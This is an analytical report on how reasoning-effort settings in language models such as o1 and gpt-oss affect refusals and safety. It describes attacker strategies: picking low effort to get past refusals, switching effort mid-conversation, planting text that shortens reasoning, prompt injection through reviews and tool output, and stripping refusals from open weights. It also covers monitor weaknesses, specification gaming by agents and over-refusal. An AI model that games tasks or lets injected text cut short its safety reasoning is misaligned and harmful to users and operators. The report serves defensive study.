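Ri and colleagues studied 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and a comparable number of harmless ones that models tend to refuse. Their classifier could usually predict at the first thinking token whether a model would refuse. A model might open its refusals with a particular phrase, so they checked whether the classifier was just picking up on the first word. A classifier that saw only that word did little better than chance. The information was in the model's internal state and became much easier to detect near the end of the prompt, so in these cases the model had largely made its assessment while reading.

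The truncation experiment, in which eight answers from the same partial draft nearly always agreed, used eight drafts per prompt and several cutting points. The measure of disagreement is 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of the eight answers that refuse. It is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. A single dissenting answer gives 4 × 1/8 × 7/8, or about 0.44, the lowest value possible unless all eight agree. After a fifth of the draft, the average was below 0.2 for all four models, so the eight answers must have been unanimous for more than half of the drafts.

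This measure compares answers that continue the same draft. It does not show whether a new draft for the same request would end differently, as happened with the small models that Pathmanathan and Huang trained.

The comparison closest to an effort setting was between thinking and no thinking. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt in both conditions and recorded whether the majority refused. The majority outcome was the same in both conditions for 70 to 97 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where thinking changed the outcome, it never clearly reduced both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. With thinking, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning complied with more requests of both types, while the smaller gpt-oss model refused more of both.

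Intermediate amounts of thinking had similar effects. As Ri and colleagues let the models complete more of their reasoning, gpt-oss-20b complied with fewer harmful requests and refused more harmless ones, while the other models generally did the opposite. Forcing the models to continue by blocking the token that ends the reasoning changed little. Methods that insert safety reminders into the reasoning also mostly reduced one type of error, either complying with harmful requests or refusing harmless ones, while increasing the other.

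The drafts often look more thoughtful than they are. Ri and colleagues labeled each sentence as leaning toward refusal, toward compliance or neither, and found that between 15 and 34 percent of drafts changed direction at least once. To test whether a change affected the outcome, they sampled 100 answers from just before it and 100 from just after. Depending on the model, 71 to 92 percent of the changes had no statistically significant effect. About three-quarters came when at least 95 of the 100 answers sampled beforehand already agreed. The changes that did have an effect nearly always shifted the answers in the direction the text suggested.

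These results are strong evidence against the idea that any thinking makes a model safer. They are weaker evidence about named effort levels, because the four models have between 7 and 20 billion parameters and three have no setting called "low". Cutting a model's reasoning short also differs from asking it to reason briefly, since a model trained to reason briefly may keep its safety check.

### How an early decision can coexist with gains from effort

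The two studies, which both include gpt-oss-20b, have compatible results, even though one seems to show that reasoning hardly affects the decision and the other that it has a large effect. This is partly because an outcome can be predictable and still depend on reasoning. A classifier may pick up on features of the prompt that will later lead the model to consider a rule in its draft, and the model may still need the draft to reach its decision. The comparison with no thinking is better evidence on whether the draft is needed, and it found that up to 30 percent of outcomes changed.

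In a typical jailbreak, the prompt contains the harmful request, even if role-play surrounds it, so the model can recognize it while reading. When the request is scattered in fragments, no single passage states it, and the final instruction is harmless on its own. The model may not have put the pieces together by the time it writes its first thinking token. In that case, either it has not yet made a decision about the harm that could be detected, or it has decided to comply and later reasoning can overturn that decision.

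Ri and colleagues mention a parallel from research on ordinary problem-solving. Researchers can often read a model's final answer from its internal state before it has reasoned, but this works much less well on hard questions than on easy ones.

Draft length matters too, so the percentage of a draft that a model uses to settle its decision is a poor guide to how much reasoning it can do without. In Fu and colleagues' test, the average high-effort draft was 3,884 characters long. A decision settled after a fifth of that draft would take about 780 characters, more than twice the length of the average low-effort draft. If the model needs those 780 characters to recognize the harm, it will seem to decide early at high effort but won't reach that decision at all at low effort. The two studies used different prompts, so this is only an illustration.

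If this account is right, the gap between effort levels should be smaller when the fragments are easy to connect. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap was 20 points with no surrounding text and 51 points in the longest texts. The first-token classifier should also do worse on scattered requests than on ordinary jailbreaks, but neither team tested this. The published drafts can't show whether the account is right, because a model that appears to switch to refusing halfway through may already have been likely to refuse. Fu and colleagues published their effort comparison only for fragmented requests. Running the same requests in one piece at low effort would show directly how much of the gap depends on disguise.

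### When more reasoning makes behavior worse

Reasoning for longer at a given setting is different from using a higher setting, and it can be a bad sign. OpenAI looked at the 5 percent of cases in which o1 models reasoned longest for a given setting. At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in those cases than in cases of typical length. The models seemed to be stuck in unproductive loops. Difficult attacks may cause both the long reasoning and the failures, so the result does not prove that the extra length made the attacks succeed more often. But attackers might benefit from making a model reason unproductively as well as from cutting its reasoning short.

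A clearer reversal appears in *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026), which tests whether models obey employment law. Models act as hiring managers and choose 25 interview questions from a list of 200. Fifty of the questions are unlawful under US federal law, such as whether a candidate has a heart condition or is pregnant, and nine attorneys checked the classification. A model choosing at random would pick unlawful questions a quarter of the time.

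Given only a job description, the models rarely picked unlawful questions. Nghiem and colleagues then added a memo presenting a company policy that required managers to assess candidates on legally prohibited criteria. They ran three models with reasoning off, low and high, 100 times in each condition. The table shows the percentage of chosen questions that were unlawful.

| Model | Reasoning off | Low | High |
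|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.4 | 80.0 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 20.0 | 35.1 | 35.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.5 | 17.3 | 22.8 |

Turning on low-effort reasoning raised the rate for Gemini and Qwen, and both increases are very unlikely to be due to chance. The rise for Sonnet was not statistically significant. Even if it is real, reasoning might not be the cause, because Sonnet's runs with reasoning also used a higher temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. The "off" setting was only approximate for Gemini, because Nghiem and colleagues could only request a budget of one thinking token and did not verify that the model stayed within it.

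Qwen's nearly identical results at low and high effort are weak evidence about the effect of effort, because its drafts were only about 11 percent longer at high effort. Gemini's drafts doubled in length, and its rate fell by about 9 points but stayed above the rate with reasoning off.

Gemini could tell which questions were unlawful, so a lack of legal knowledge doesn't explain these failures. In the main experiment, with reasoning off, it chose unlawful questions 36.9 percent of the time on average across four kinds of pressure. An instruction that named the relevant statutes and told it to comply with the law reduced this to 1.2 percent. Without that instruction, it gave priority to the memo. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that Gemini and Qwen became more willing to do what the memo asked when they deliberated more.

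The kind of pressure also matters. When the memo was a hiring manager's personal request to ask about candidates' home lives and health, Gemini's average rate fell from 51.1 percent with reasoning off to 35.5 percent at low effort. The drop was uneven, with no change in the typical pair of runs, and was not statistically significant. Still, nothing suggests that reasoning made Gemini more obedient to improper requests in general. The increase appeared when the instruction looked like official policy.

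This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. If an employer had turned on Gemini's reasoning to make it more careful while a policy like this was in force, about 20 of the 25 questions they received would have been unlawful, instead of 16.

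## Who could exploit a low-effort setting, and what they would gain

A user can select a low-effort setting to get past a refusal. An operator can select it to save money, leaving its own customers less protected. An outsider who can't change the setting can still write text that makes the model reason less.

### A user who picks a low level

Anyone with an API key or an app that has an effort menu could exploit a low-effort setting. The victims, such as people who receive a scam email, are usually outside the conversation, so apart from the user, only the provider is in a position to notice the misuse. The provider processes both the request and the setting, but a low setting is poor evidence of bad intent. Anthropic tells people who want to stretch their usage limit that a frontier model at lower effort often outperforms an older model at maximum effort, so many ordinary requests presumably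 use low effort.

OpenAI's red-teaming trial on o1-preview, with its averages of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, gives a rough idea of what the attacker gains. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1/11, ten attempts give 1 − (10/11)^10, or about 61 percent. With p = 1/22.6, they give about 36 percent.

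| Attempts | At least one success, lowest level (%) | At least one success, highest level (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 61 | 36 |
| 25 | 91 | 68 |
| 50 | 99 | 90 |

The gap peaks at about 27 points after 15 attempts and then shrinks. The setting therefore matters most to an attacker whose attempts are limited, for instance because the provider suspends accounts after repeated violations. Someone who can try 50 times will probably succeed at either level.

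The independence assumption hides large differences between requests. If half of an attacker's requests succeed with probability 2/11 per attempt and the other half never succeed, the average is still 1/11, but only 43 percent of the requests have succeeded after ten attempts, and the share can never exceed 50 percent. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of variation in attacks on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and other models with 159 harmful prompts. The formula fitted each prompt separately, but the average over all prompts rose more slowly because a few had a tiny chance of success. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) fitted a model of repeated attacks to five small open-weight language models. For one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a one-standard-deviation difference in a prompt's difficulty changes its chance of success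 by a factor of about six.

The same variation appears when a request is repeated word for word. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model responded to each of 50 harmful requests 100 times. Manual inspection found at least one harmful answer for about 42 percent of the requests and none for the rest.

Human attackers also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed, and they can reuse a prompt that has worked. Assuming that attempts are independent overstates attackers' progress on the hardest requests and understates it where they can learn.

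A user who can choose any effort level effectively faces the weakest one. If a request succeeds with probability p(e) at effort level e, an attacker who knows the model well can choose the level with the highest p(e), and adding another level can only raise that maximum or leave it unchanged. An attacker who doesn't know which level is weakest can try them all. Suppose a model complies with 8 of 100 harmful requests at low effort and 6 at high effort, and that 3 requests succeed at both. A user who tries both levels gets 11 answers, while a safety report that averaged the two levels would give a figure of 7.

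The lowest effort setting may not be the easiest to exploit. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested three Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful queries, with thinking on and off. Thinking raised the share of harmful answers for all three. For the largest, the share rose from 30.9 to 41.5 percent, so an attacker using that model would leave thinking on.

OpenAI's trial and the studies by Fu and colleagues and by Ri and colleagues are controlled experiments that show what an attacker could do. None of them examined records of misuse, so they do not show whether anyone has chosen a low setting to attack a model outside a test.

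### Whether a low-effort answer is worth having

The main counterargument is that low effort weakens the answer as well as the refusal, so an attacker who gets past the refusal may gain nothing useful from the reply.

In the o1-preview trial, an attempt was about 2.05 times as likely to succeed at the lowest level as at the highest (22.6/11). The attacker therefore gains more per attempt at the lowest level as long as the answer is worth more than 49 percent (1/2.05) of what it would be worth at the highest. The table compares four tasks with that threshold.

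| Task and model | Less reasoning | More reasoning | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended writing, Qwen3-8B (off and on) | 71.2 | 71.8 | 99 |
| Finding software vulnerabilities with feedback, GLM-5.1 (low and high) | 25.0 | 38.3 | 65 |
| Finding software vulnerabilities without feedback, GLM-5.1 (low and high) | 6.7 | 18.3 | 36 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B (off and on) | 20.9 | 67.3 | 31 |

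The writing and mathematics scores come from *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and the vulnerability scores come from *SWE-Test* (2026). The threshold is only a guide, because it comes from a different model and a writing score does not directly measure value to a scammer. The vulnerability results are also uncertain. With 60 trials per setting, the 13-point gap with feedback has a standard error of about 8 points, and without feedback the model did slightly worse at medium effort than at low. Still, the contrast between writing and mathematics is far too large to be noise.

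Longer technical attacks seem to need a lot of computation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how performance in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grew with the number of tokens a model could spend on a task. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8 percent of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed a simulated network attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with less than 30 million. By contrast, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions.

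These tests limited total tokens rather than effort, and the main ones ran at high or xhigh effort. They show that hard cyberattacks take a lot of work, but an agent at low effort might still do that work in many short steps.

Models recall facts almost as well at low effort. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) asked 14 reasoning models factual questions without access to search. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many thinking tokens at higher effort, but its accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers rose as it reasoned longer, by over 15 percentage points on one set of questions. In the models they examined, most of the new errors were on questions the model had declined to answer when it reasoned less. Someone looking for a single forbidden fact may therefore lose nothing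 by choosing low effort.

Turning reasoning off weakens a model more than turning it down, so an attacker who needs the model to recall facts may do better with a low level of reasoning than with none. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 models recall even simple facts. Part of the benefit did not depend on what the model wrote. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with a meaningless phrase repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2 percent, compared with 20.6 percent with reasoning off. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models recalled facts 6.9 percent worse on average when forced to leave their reasoning empty.

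Evidence on persuasion, which matters for scams and propaganda, is thinner. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) tested how well models persuade one another. Turning on thinking made Gemini less persuasive by 8.7 points on average and changed the results of two other models by less than 3 points. People may respond differently than models do.

The counterargument also weakens as models improve. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 at lower effort often outperforms earlier models at xhigh. An attacker who needs only the capability of an earlier model could get it from a newer one at a low setting.

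A prompt that works at low effort may also work at high effort, where the attacker gets a better answer. In the o1-preview trial, 19 percent of the prompts that had succeeded at any of the four lower levels also succeeded at the highest. The rate for prompts found at the lowest level alone is unknown. If it is similar, searching at a cheap, weak level and reusing the successful prompts at a strong one could be an efficient way to attack. The capability objection is therefore strongest for difficult technical work where a working prompt does not carry over to higher effort, and weakest for writing and recall.

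### Changing the level partway through a conversation

An attacker could also combine weak refusals with a capable answer by changing the effort level within a conversation. They could get the model to accept a harmful project at low effort, then switch to high effort for the difficult part. By then the conversation would contain the model's agreement to help, similar to the examples of compliance that some jailbreaks fill a prompt with. Switching from high to low could also help the attacker if the model judges a harmful last step less carefully after a long harmless discussion.

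OpenAI and Fu and colleagues measured each effort level separately, so their comparisons don't show whether switching levels mid-conversation adds to the risk. A direct test would run the same conversation in four versions: low effort throughout, high throughout, low then high, and high then low. If the model gave more harmful help after switching from low to high than it did at high effort throughout, its early agreement at low effort would be carrying over. The tester would also need to score how useful the help was, since the attacker switches to high effort to get a better answer.

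### An operator who picks a low level to save money

An operator can choose a low-effort setting with only ordinary API access and may not know that the choice affects safety. This puts its customers and anyone else affected by its product at risk. For example, a shop's AI assistant that reads product reviews could follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in one of them. The customer did not choose the setting and usually can't see it. Malicious customers also benefit, because they get a low-effort model without having to select one.

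Operators have a good reason to choose low effort, because it costs less. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic recommends using low and medium "liberally" wherever an operator's tests show that quality holds up. But tests of quality on ordinary work may not include any attacks. If one page in 10,000 contains hidden instructions, a sample of 500 pages has about a 5 percent chance of including one. The product would almost certainly pass the test even if low effort had made it easier to hijack.

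Higher effort is not always safer for an operator, however. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often agents exploited flaws in their tasks instead of doing what the designers intended. All six models did this more often at high effort than at low, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. With no reasoning, the two Claude models had the highest rate or tied for it. In a simulated sales task, more effort made the Claude models exploit the task less often but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro exploit it more often. Lowering effort could therefore reduce one kind of misbehavior and increase another. In the hiring tests, for example, some models broke the law more often with reasoning on.

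The operator is in the best position to notice a problem, because it can compare the number of thinking tokens in each response with complaints and failed actions. The provider could notice patterns across many operators. Checking the effort setting alone would not be enough, because standing instructions also affect how readily Anthropic's models think. A model set to high effort could still seldom reason.

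### Text that makes the model reason less

An outsider only needs a way to place text where a model will read it, such as a web page, an email or a shared file, and does not need an account with the provider. The victim may be the user, whose agent sends private data to a stranger, or the operator, whose system takes an unauthorized action, although neither has changed any setting.

OpenAI tested this kind of attack in 2025 and called it "Think Less". The researchers compared a standard jailbreak, which fills the prompt with 64 examples of a model doing what the attacker wants, with a version also meant to shorten the model's reasoning. They built the second version around a prompt that human red-teamers had discovered. They ran both on o1-mini and o1-preview across a range of tasks and at several levels of requested compute.

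The Think Less version was effective against o1-mini and less successful against o1-preview. It also reduced o1-mini's compute much more than o1-preview's, which supports the explanation that the attack works by making the model reason less. OpenAI cautions that other prompts might fool o1-preview. Both models are now old, so the result shows that this kind of attack can work, but not how well current models resist it.

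Later work describes other ways to get the same effect. According to *When LLMs Copy to Think* (2025), malicious text in material that a model reads can make it stop reasoning early and become less accurate at tasks such as finding flaws in code. An attacker could use this to get harmful software past an automated reviewer. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) also covers attacks that tamper with training data so that a model skips its reasoning whenever a certain trigger appears. These attacks require far more access than planting text on a web page does, and the person who later uses the model may never learn about the trigger.

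OpenAI points out that defenders have an advantage because a monitor can detect unusually short reasoning and flag it. According to the survey, defenses that read the reasoning fail when there is none. These points are compatible because a monitor can count thinking tokens without interpreting any text.

Short reasoning is also common in harmless conversations, which makes these attacks hard to detect. Suppose a provider handles a million requests, of which 100 contain an attack that shortens reasoning. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other requests would raise about 20,000 alarms, and only 90 of them would be real. So few real attacks would not justify blocking every flagged request, but they might justify a second check by another program. Comparing each request with similar ones at the same effort level should reduce false alarms.

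A length monitor would also miss many attacks. OpenAI checked whether its other attacks worked by shortening the reasoning, and found that in most cases they barely changed its length, and some made it longer. In a few cases, an automated attacker found it could distract a model with unrelated work, which used an abnormally large amount of compute. A monitor should therefore look for unusually long reasoning too. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) describes an attack that replaces the model's reasoning with a plan written by the attacker, which need not look short.

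The monitor works best where the model normally reasons at length. If an operator has already chosen low effort to save money, a two-sentence draft is normal, so an outsider's attempt to shorten the reasoning is harder to detect, even if it is no more likely to succeed.

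## Open-weight models: the case of gpt-oss

A monitor or a fixed effort setting works only if a responsible party controls the computers that run the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model's parameters (its weights) and run it themselves. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 under a license that lets people use, modify and redistribute them, and 14 platforms and software projects supported them at launch. The smaller model needs only 16 GB of memory, so it can run on many home computers. Other people use the models through a host, a company that runs them on its own machines and sells access. The host then acts as the provider, and OpenAI does not see the requests.

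### How the model receives its setting

gpt-oss takes its effort level from a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system message, a block of text at the start of the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), one sentence there is enough to set it. Claude's effort value also ends up in the prompt, but Anthropic's software inserts it. Anyone who runs gpt-oss can write the line, change it or leave it out.

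OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to resolve conflicting instructions by rank. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the order, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant, tool. Assistant messages are the model's own, and tool messages contain whatever a search engine or other program returns, so instructions hidden in a web page should rank last.

Suppose a travel agency builds a booking assistant on a hosted copy of gpt-oss. The host writes the system message, which ranks above the other messages and contains the effort level, the date and the list of built-in tools. The agency writes the developer message, which contains its standing instructions, and the customer writes the user message. The host controls the effort level because neither the agency nor the customer can write in the system message.

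Hosts can, however, let whoever sends a request choose the effort level. vLLM, an open-source program that many hosts use to serve models, composes the system message itself and fills in the effort level from the incoming request. Microsoft Azure's *openai gpt oss 20b* (2025) shows a sample request with the effort field set to medium. The agency can therefore choose "low" without writing the system message, and its customers can too if it puts an effort menu in its app.

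The ranking also depends on the format of the request. vLLM's code turns any text that the caller labels "system" into a developer message in the Responses API, but keeps it as a system message in the chat format. vLLM's *gpt-oss-20b*, a guide to running the model, has the caller set the level in the second way, by sending "Reasoning: high" as a system message. A host that wants to keep control of effort has to check which formats its server accepts.

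### What OpenAI measured at each level

OpenAI published capability scores for both models at all three effort levels. The table shows some of the scores for gpt-oss-120b, which had no outside tools except in the software test. The last column is the low-effort score divided by the high-effort score.

| Test | Low (%) | Medium (%) | High (%) | Share kept at low (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 | 54 |
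| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 47.9 | 52.6 | 62.4 | 77 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 | 84 |
| MMLU (college-level exams) | 85.9 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 95 |

Someone who gets past a refusal at low effort thus loses nearly half of the model's accuracy on hard mathematics but only a twentieth on exam questions, which is consistent with the earlier evidence on recall. People with their own hardware can avoid this loss by running the model at high effort, if they are willing to wait. At high effort, the smaller model scored 91.7 percent on AIME 2025, far above the larger model at low effort.

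The safety results are less detailed. For disallowed content and jailbreaks, OpenAI gives one figure per model and category and does not state the effort level. Against known jailbreaks, gpt-oss-120b gave safe answers 98 to 99 percent of the time. On a harder set of long conversations that resemble real use, its results ranged from 69 percent for advice on nonviolent crime to 97 percent in the best category. If those figures come from high effort, a host that runs the model at low effort can't assume they apply to its service.

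The closest thing to a safety comparison across effort levels is HealthBench, which OpenAI used to measure both safety and performance. On the part that several physicians had validated, gpt-oss-120b scored 90.6, 90.8 and 89.9 percent at low, medium and high effort. These scores are mildly reassuring about medical advice, but they don't measure refusals.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying content, reprinted the gpt-oss safety figures for comparison, again without giving effort levels. It did give the results of a multilingual exam at all three levels.

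Outside tests conflict on whether higher reasoning effort makes gpt-oss safer. Fu and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b handled disguised requests far more safely at high effort than at low. *Strong but Brittle* found that effort made practically no difference, and two of the three attacks tested succeeded more than 85 percent of the time at every level. One of those attacks replaces the model's own reasoning, which may explain why a higher setting did not help. Neither result covers plain harmful requests, which are part of OpenAI's tables.

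### Whether a user can override the host

Even if a host fixes the effort level, a user might persuade the model to use a different one. OpenAI's tests of the ranking give some indirect evidence. In each test, a higher-ranked message contains an instruction to withhold something, and the user tries to obtain it. The table shows how often the models followed the higher-ranked message, with OpenAI's hosted model o4-mini for comparison.

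| What the user tries to obtain | gpt-oss-120b (%) | gpt-oss-20b (%) | o4-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text of the system message | 83.2 | 88.1 | 99.3 |
| "Access granted", without meeting a secret condition | 78.0 | 63.9 | 91.7 |
| A phrase that the system message forbids | 91.2 | 79.3 | 93.7 |
| A password in the system message | 96.5 | 94.7 | 98.2 |
| A phrase that the developer message forbids | 90.9 | 66.1 | 91.2 |
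| A password in the developer message | 100.0 | 94.6 | 94.7 |

In the second test, gpt-oss-120b failed 22 percent of the time and o4-mini about 8 percent. gpt-oss-120b did better than o4-mini only at protecting a developer's password. OpenAI has no explanation for the generally weaker results. It notes that both gpt-oss models resist known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, but that a developer who tries to block a jailbreak with an instruction in the system message may get less protection from it. A host that runs gpt-oss at low effort therefore can't rely on system-message instructions to make up for the reduced reasoning.

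The results show that user text sometimes overrides system text, but they don't show how often a user could change the amount of reasoning. Every test concerns something the model must keep out of its answer. The line "Reasoning: high" forbids nothing, so a user who writes "answer at once" does not clearly contradict it, and the model might comply without violating the ranking. But training has also taught the model to match the length of its reasoning to that line, and it may continue to do so whatever the user writes. A host could find out by fixing the level at high, adding various requests for brevity to the user message, and counting the reasoning tokens.

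The ranking may itself depend on reasoning. In an example from OpenAI, standing instructions forbid gpt-oss-120b to say "5" in any form, and a user asks what "chive" becomes if an "f" replaces the "ch". The model works out in its draft that the answer is "five", notices that the rule probably covers it, and replies that the word stands for a number of about 4.73. As with the ROT13 request to o1, it had to solve a puzzle to see that a rule applied. With a shorter draft, it might have replied with the forbidden word. OpenAI does not report its ranking tests by effort level either, so the size of this effect is unknown.

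### Why the setting might not matter

Someone who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing and then run it at high effort, which gives them full compliance and full capability. They don't need the low-effort setting, which offers less of both.

OpenAI expected attackers to train the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, and tried this itself before the release. It gave gpt-oss-120b extra reinforcement learning that rewarded answers to unsafe prompts, a method it says can be highly effective. It then trained one version further on biology and another on cybersecurity, and tested both at the highest reasoning setting. Neither reached OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability, and on most of the biology tests some existing open-weight model came close to the biology version. OpenAI based its decision to release the weights partly on these findings, and did not assume that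 the refusals would survive.

Retraining takes skill and computing power, but only one person has to do it, because they can publish the result for everyone else to download. Other changes are easier. In a discussion on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, a user describes how to turn off gpt-oss's reasoning altogether with a small edit to the file that formats prompts. OpenAI can't prevent any of this, and it can't withdraw copies that people already have.

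The argument is convincing for people who run the weights themselves, but it does not apply to attacks on someone else's copy. A customer of the travel agency can't retrain the booking assistant, and neither can a stranger who hides instructions in a hotel review. Retraining a separate copy would not give that stranger access to the agency's bookings or its customers' passport numbers. The attack has to work on the model the agency uses, at the effort level that the agency or its host has chosen.

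How much this reply matters depends on how many deployments run the model as OpenAI released it. LM Studio's *gpt-oss-20b* page lists 1.1 million downloads of the standard version in that app alone. Some of those users may have since modified the model or switched to someone else's modified copy, so it is plausible but unproven that most deployments are unmodified.

### How a host can weaken the model without knowing it

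OpenAI's own description may lead a host to choose low effort. Its *gpt-oss-20b* page on Hugging Face describes low effort as giving "Fast responses for general dialogue", which is what a chat service wants. *Run OpenAI’s gpt-oss model with vLLM*, sample code from the cloud company Modal, uses low effort for its test prompt to make the model run a bit faster. Neither source mentions that the level might affect refusals.

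Some hosts also let customers set a thinking budget, which limits the number of tokens the model can spend on reasoning. Parasail's *GPT-OSS 20b and 120b* guide describes this option alongside the three named levels and gives an example with a limit of 40 tokens. At roughly four characters per token, that is about half the length of the average low-effort draft in Fu and colleagues' test of gpt-oss-20b. If the server forces an answer at that point, the model may not have considered any rule.

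A host can also change the effort level by accident. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025 32 times at each of several hosts, always requesting high effort. Most hosts had a median score of 93.3 percent, but Microsoft's Azure had 80.0. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure was using an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort field, so every request ran at medium. This fits OpenAI's own figure for medium effort on the same test, which is also 80.0. After the fix, Azure also scored 93.3.

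This error would have affected safety in both directions, because customers who asked for high effort got less reasoning than they wanted and those who asked for low effort got more. It would also have misled anyone who tested refusals on Azure at low and high effort, since all their requests would have run at medium and the setting would have seemed harmless.

Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested gpt-oss-20b only at low effort, partly because they considered this a realistic choice for a business that wants to save computing power. They drew 50 harmful goals from HarmBench, a standard collection, and kept the 38 that the model refused when asked directly. A second model then rewrote each request up to four times in response to the refusals, and 15 of the 38 (39 percent) succeeded. Nine of the successes used role-play and six used appeals to authority.

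They also inserted the 15 successful prompts at 29 points in the work of a simulated sales assistant made up of six cooperating agents. On average, the prompts worked 57 percent of the time as user messages and 40 percent as tool output. The lower figure is consistent with tool output coming last in the ranking, but it is still high for text that should have no authority. Without a run at high effort, the results don't show how much of this weakness comes from the effort setting. But they reflect how a cost-conscious host might run the model, which OpenAI's tables may not.

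### Safeguards that remain

Data filtering and safety training are two safeguards that stay with a model's weights after release. OpenAI filtered hazardous material, especially on biological weapons, out of the text it used to train gpt-oss, and the model lacks the knowledge removed this way at every effort level unless someone adds it back. If developers also train a model to refuse harmful requests at low effort as well as high, an unmodified copy keeps that behavior whichever level a host selects. Developers have to find and fix any flaws at low effort before release, because those flaws will remain in every copy already downloaded.

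Heavier safety training can make a model refuse more harmless questions. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model that other researchers had retrained for safety. Neither version fulfilled any harmful request that appeared in one piece. When the requests were split into fragments, the two versions gave unsafe responses 18 and 45 percent of the time, and their refusals of harmless questions rose from 1.6 percent to 41.2 and 36.4 percent. A developer who trained a model this way to make it safe at low effort could make it annoying to use at every effort level, and users might then prefer a retrained copy that never refuses.

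Hosts can also train the model further. OpenAI points out that developers can fine-tune gpt-oss against the jailbreaks they encounter, so a host that needs fast replies could do this training at low effort. Alternatively, it could ignore the effort field in requests and set the level itself. That limit would apply only on the host's own machines, though, and a user who objects could send the same request to a competitor that runs the same model.

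Hosts can also use a separate classifier. OpenAI released one for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, in two sizes retrained from the gpt-oss models. A host gives the classifier a written policy and a piece of content, and the classifier reasons about whether the content violates the policy. Because it can examine the finished answer as well as the request, it may catch a harmful procedure that the chat model assembled from harmless-looking fragments.

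OpenAI tested the models with several policies at once and counted a response as correct only if every label was right. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3 percent and gpt-oss-120b scored 32.5 percent. This strict scoring lowers both figures. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86 percent of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 47 percent of the time. The gap was much smaller on an older moderation test, where the safeguard model scored 82.9 percent and gpt-oss-120b scored 80.4 percent on a measure that accounts for both missed violations and false alarms.

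gpt-oss-safeguard also has low, medium and high effort settings, and OpenAI did not publish its classification accuracy at each. A host that chooses low effort for both models to save time could weaken both checks together. At least the user doesn't normally choose the classifier's level. The temptation to economize is real, since OpenAI warns that the classifier can be slow and costly to run on all of a platform's content. For its own similar system, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide what needs a closer look, and sometimes lets the slower check finish after the user has received an answer. It also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can be more accurate.

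The safeguard model is not a safer substitute for the chat model either. OpenAI advises against using it that way, and Cisco, a networking company that sells security software for AI systems, tested it in that role. Single-message attacks succeeded 12.3 percent of the time against the larger safeguard model and 7.2 percent against gpt-oss-120b. When attackers could continue the conversation, the rates rose to 78.6 and 61.2 percent. Cisco did not compare effort levels, and it tested the models without the filters that a careful host would add.

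### Newer open-weight models

Later open-weight models have kept the text-based setting but not gpt-oss's three levels. Friendli's *How does reasoning_effort work?*, a help page from another host, explains that each model accepts its own set of values, which may include none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The chat template, a file that comes with the model and turns a conversation into a prompt, determines which values work, how each changes the prompt and which is the default. Friendli's example is the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

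The developer of a newer model can thus choose a cautious default and leave out the "none" option, and a host that follows the template, as Friendli does, will pass those choices on to its customers. But the template is a text file that anyone running the model can edit. Defaults also differ between models, so a host that switches models and never sets the effort field may change how much reasoning its service does without changing its own code.

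## Requiring a minimum amount of reasoning on sensitive requests

A minimum deliberation rule requires a model to reason at least a set amount on some or all requests, whatever effort level the user or operator has chosen. A provider can enforce the rule on its own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model can only recommend it. The hard part is deciding which requests to cover, because the ones that most need reasoning often look harmless.

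### Four designs

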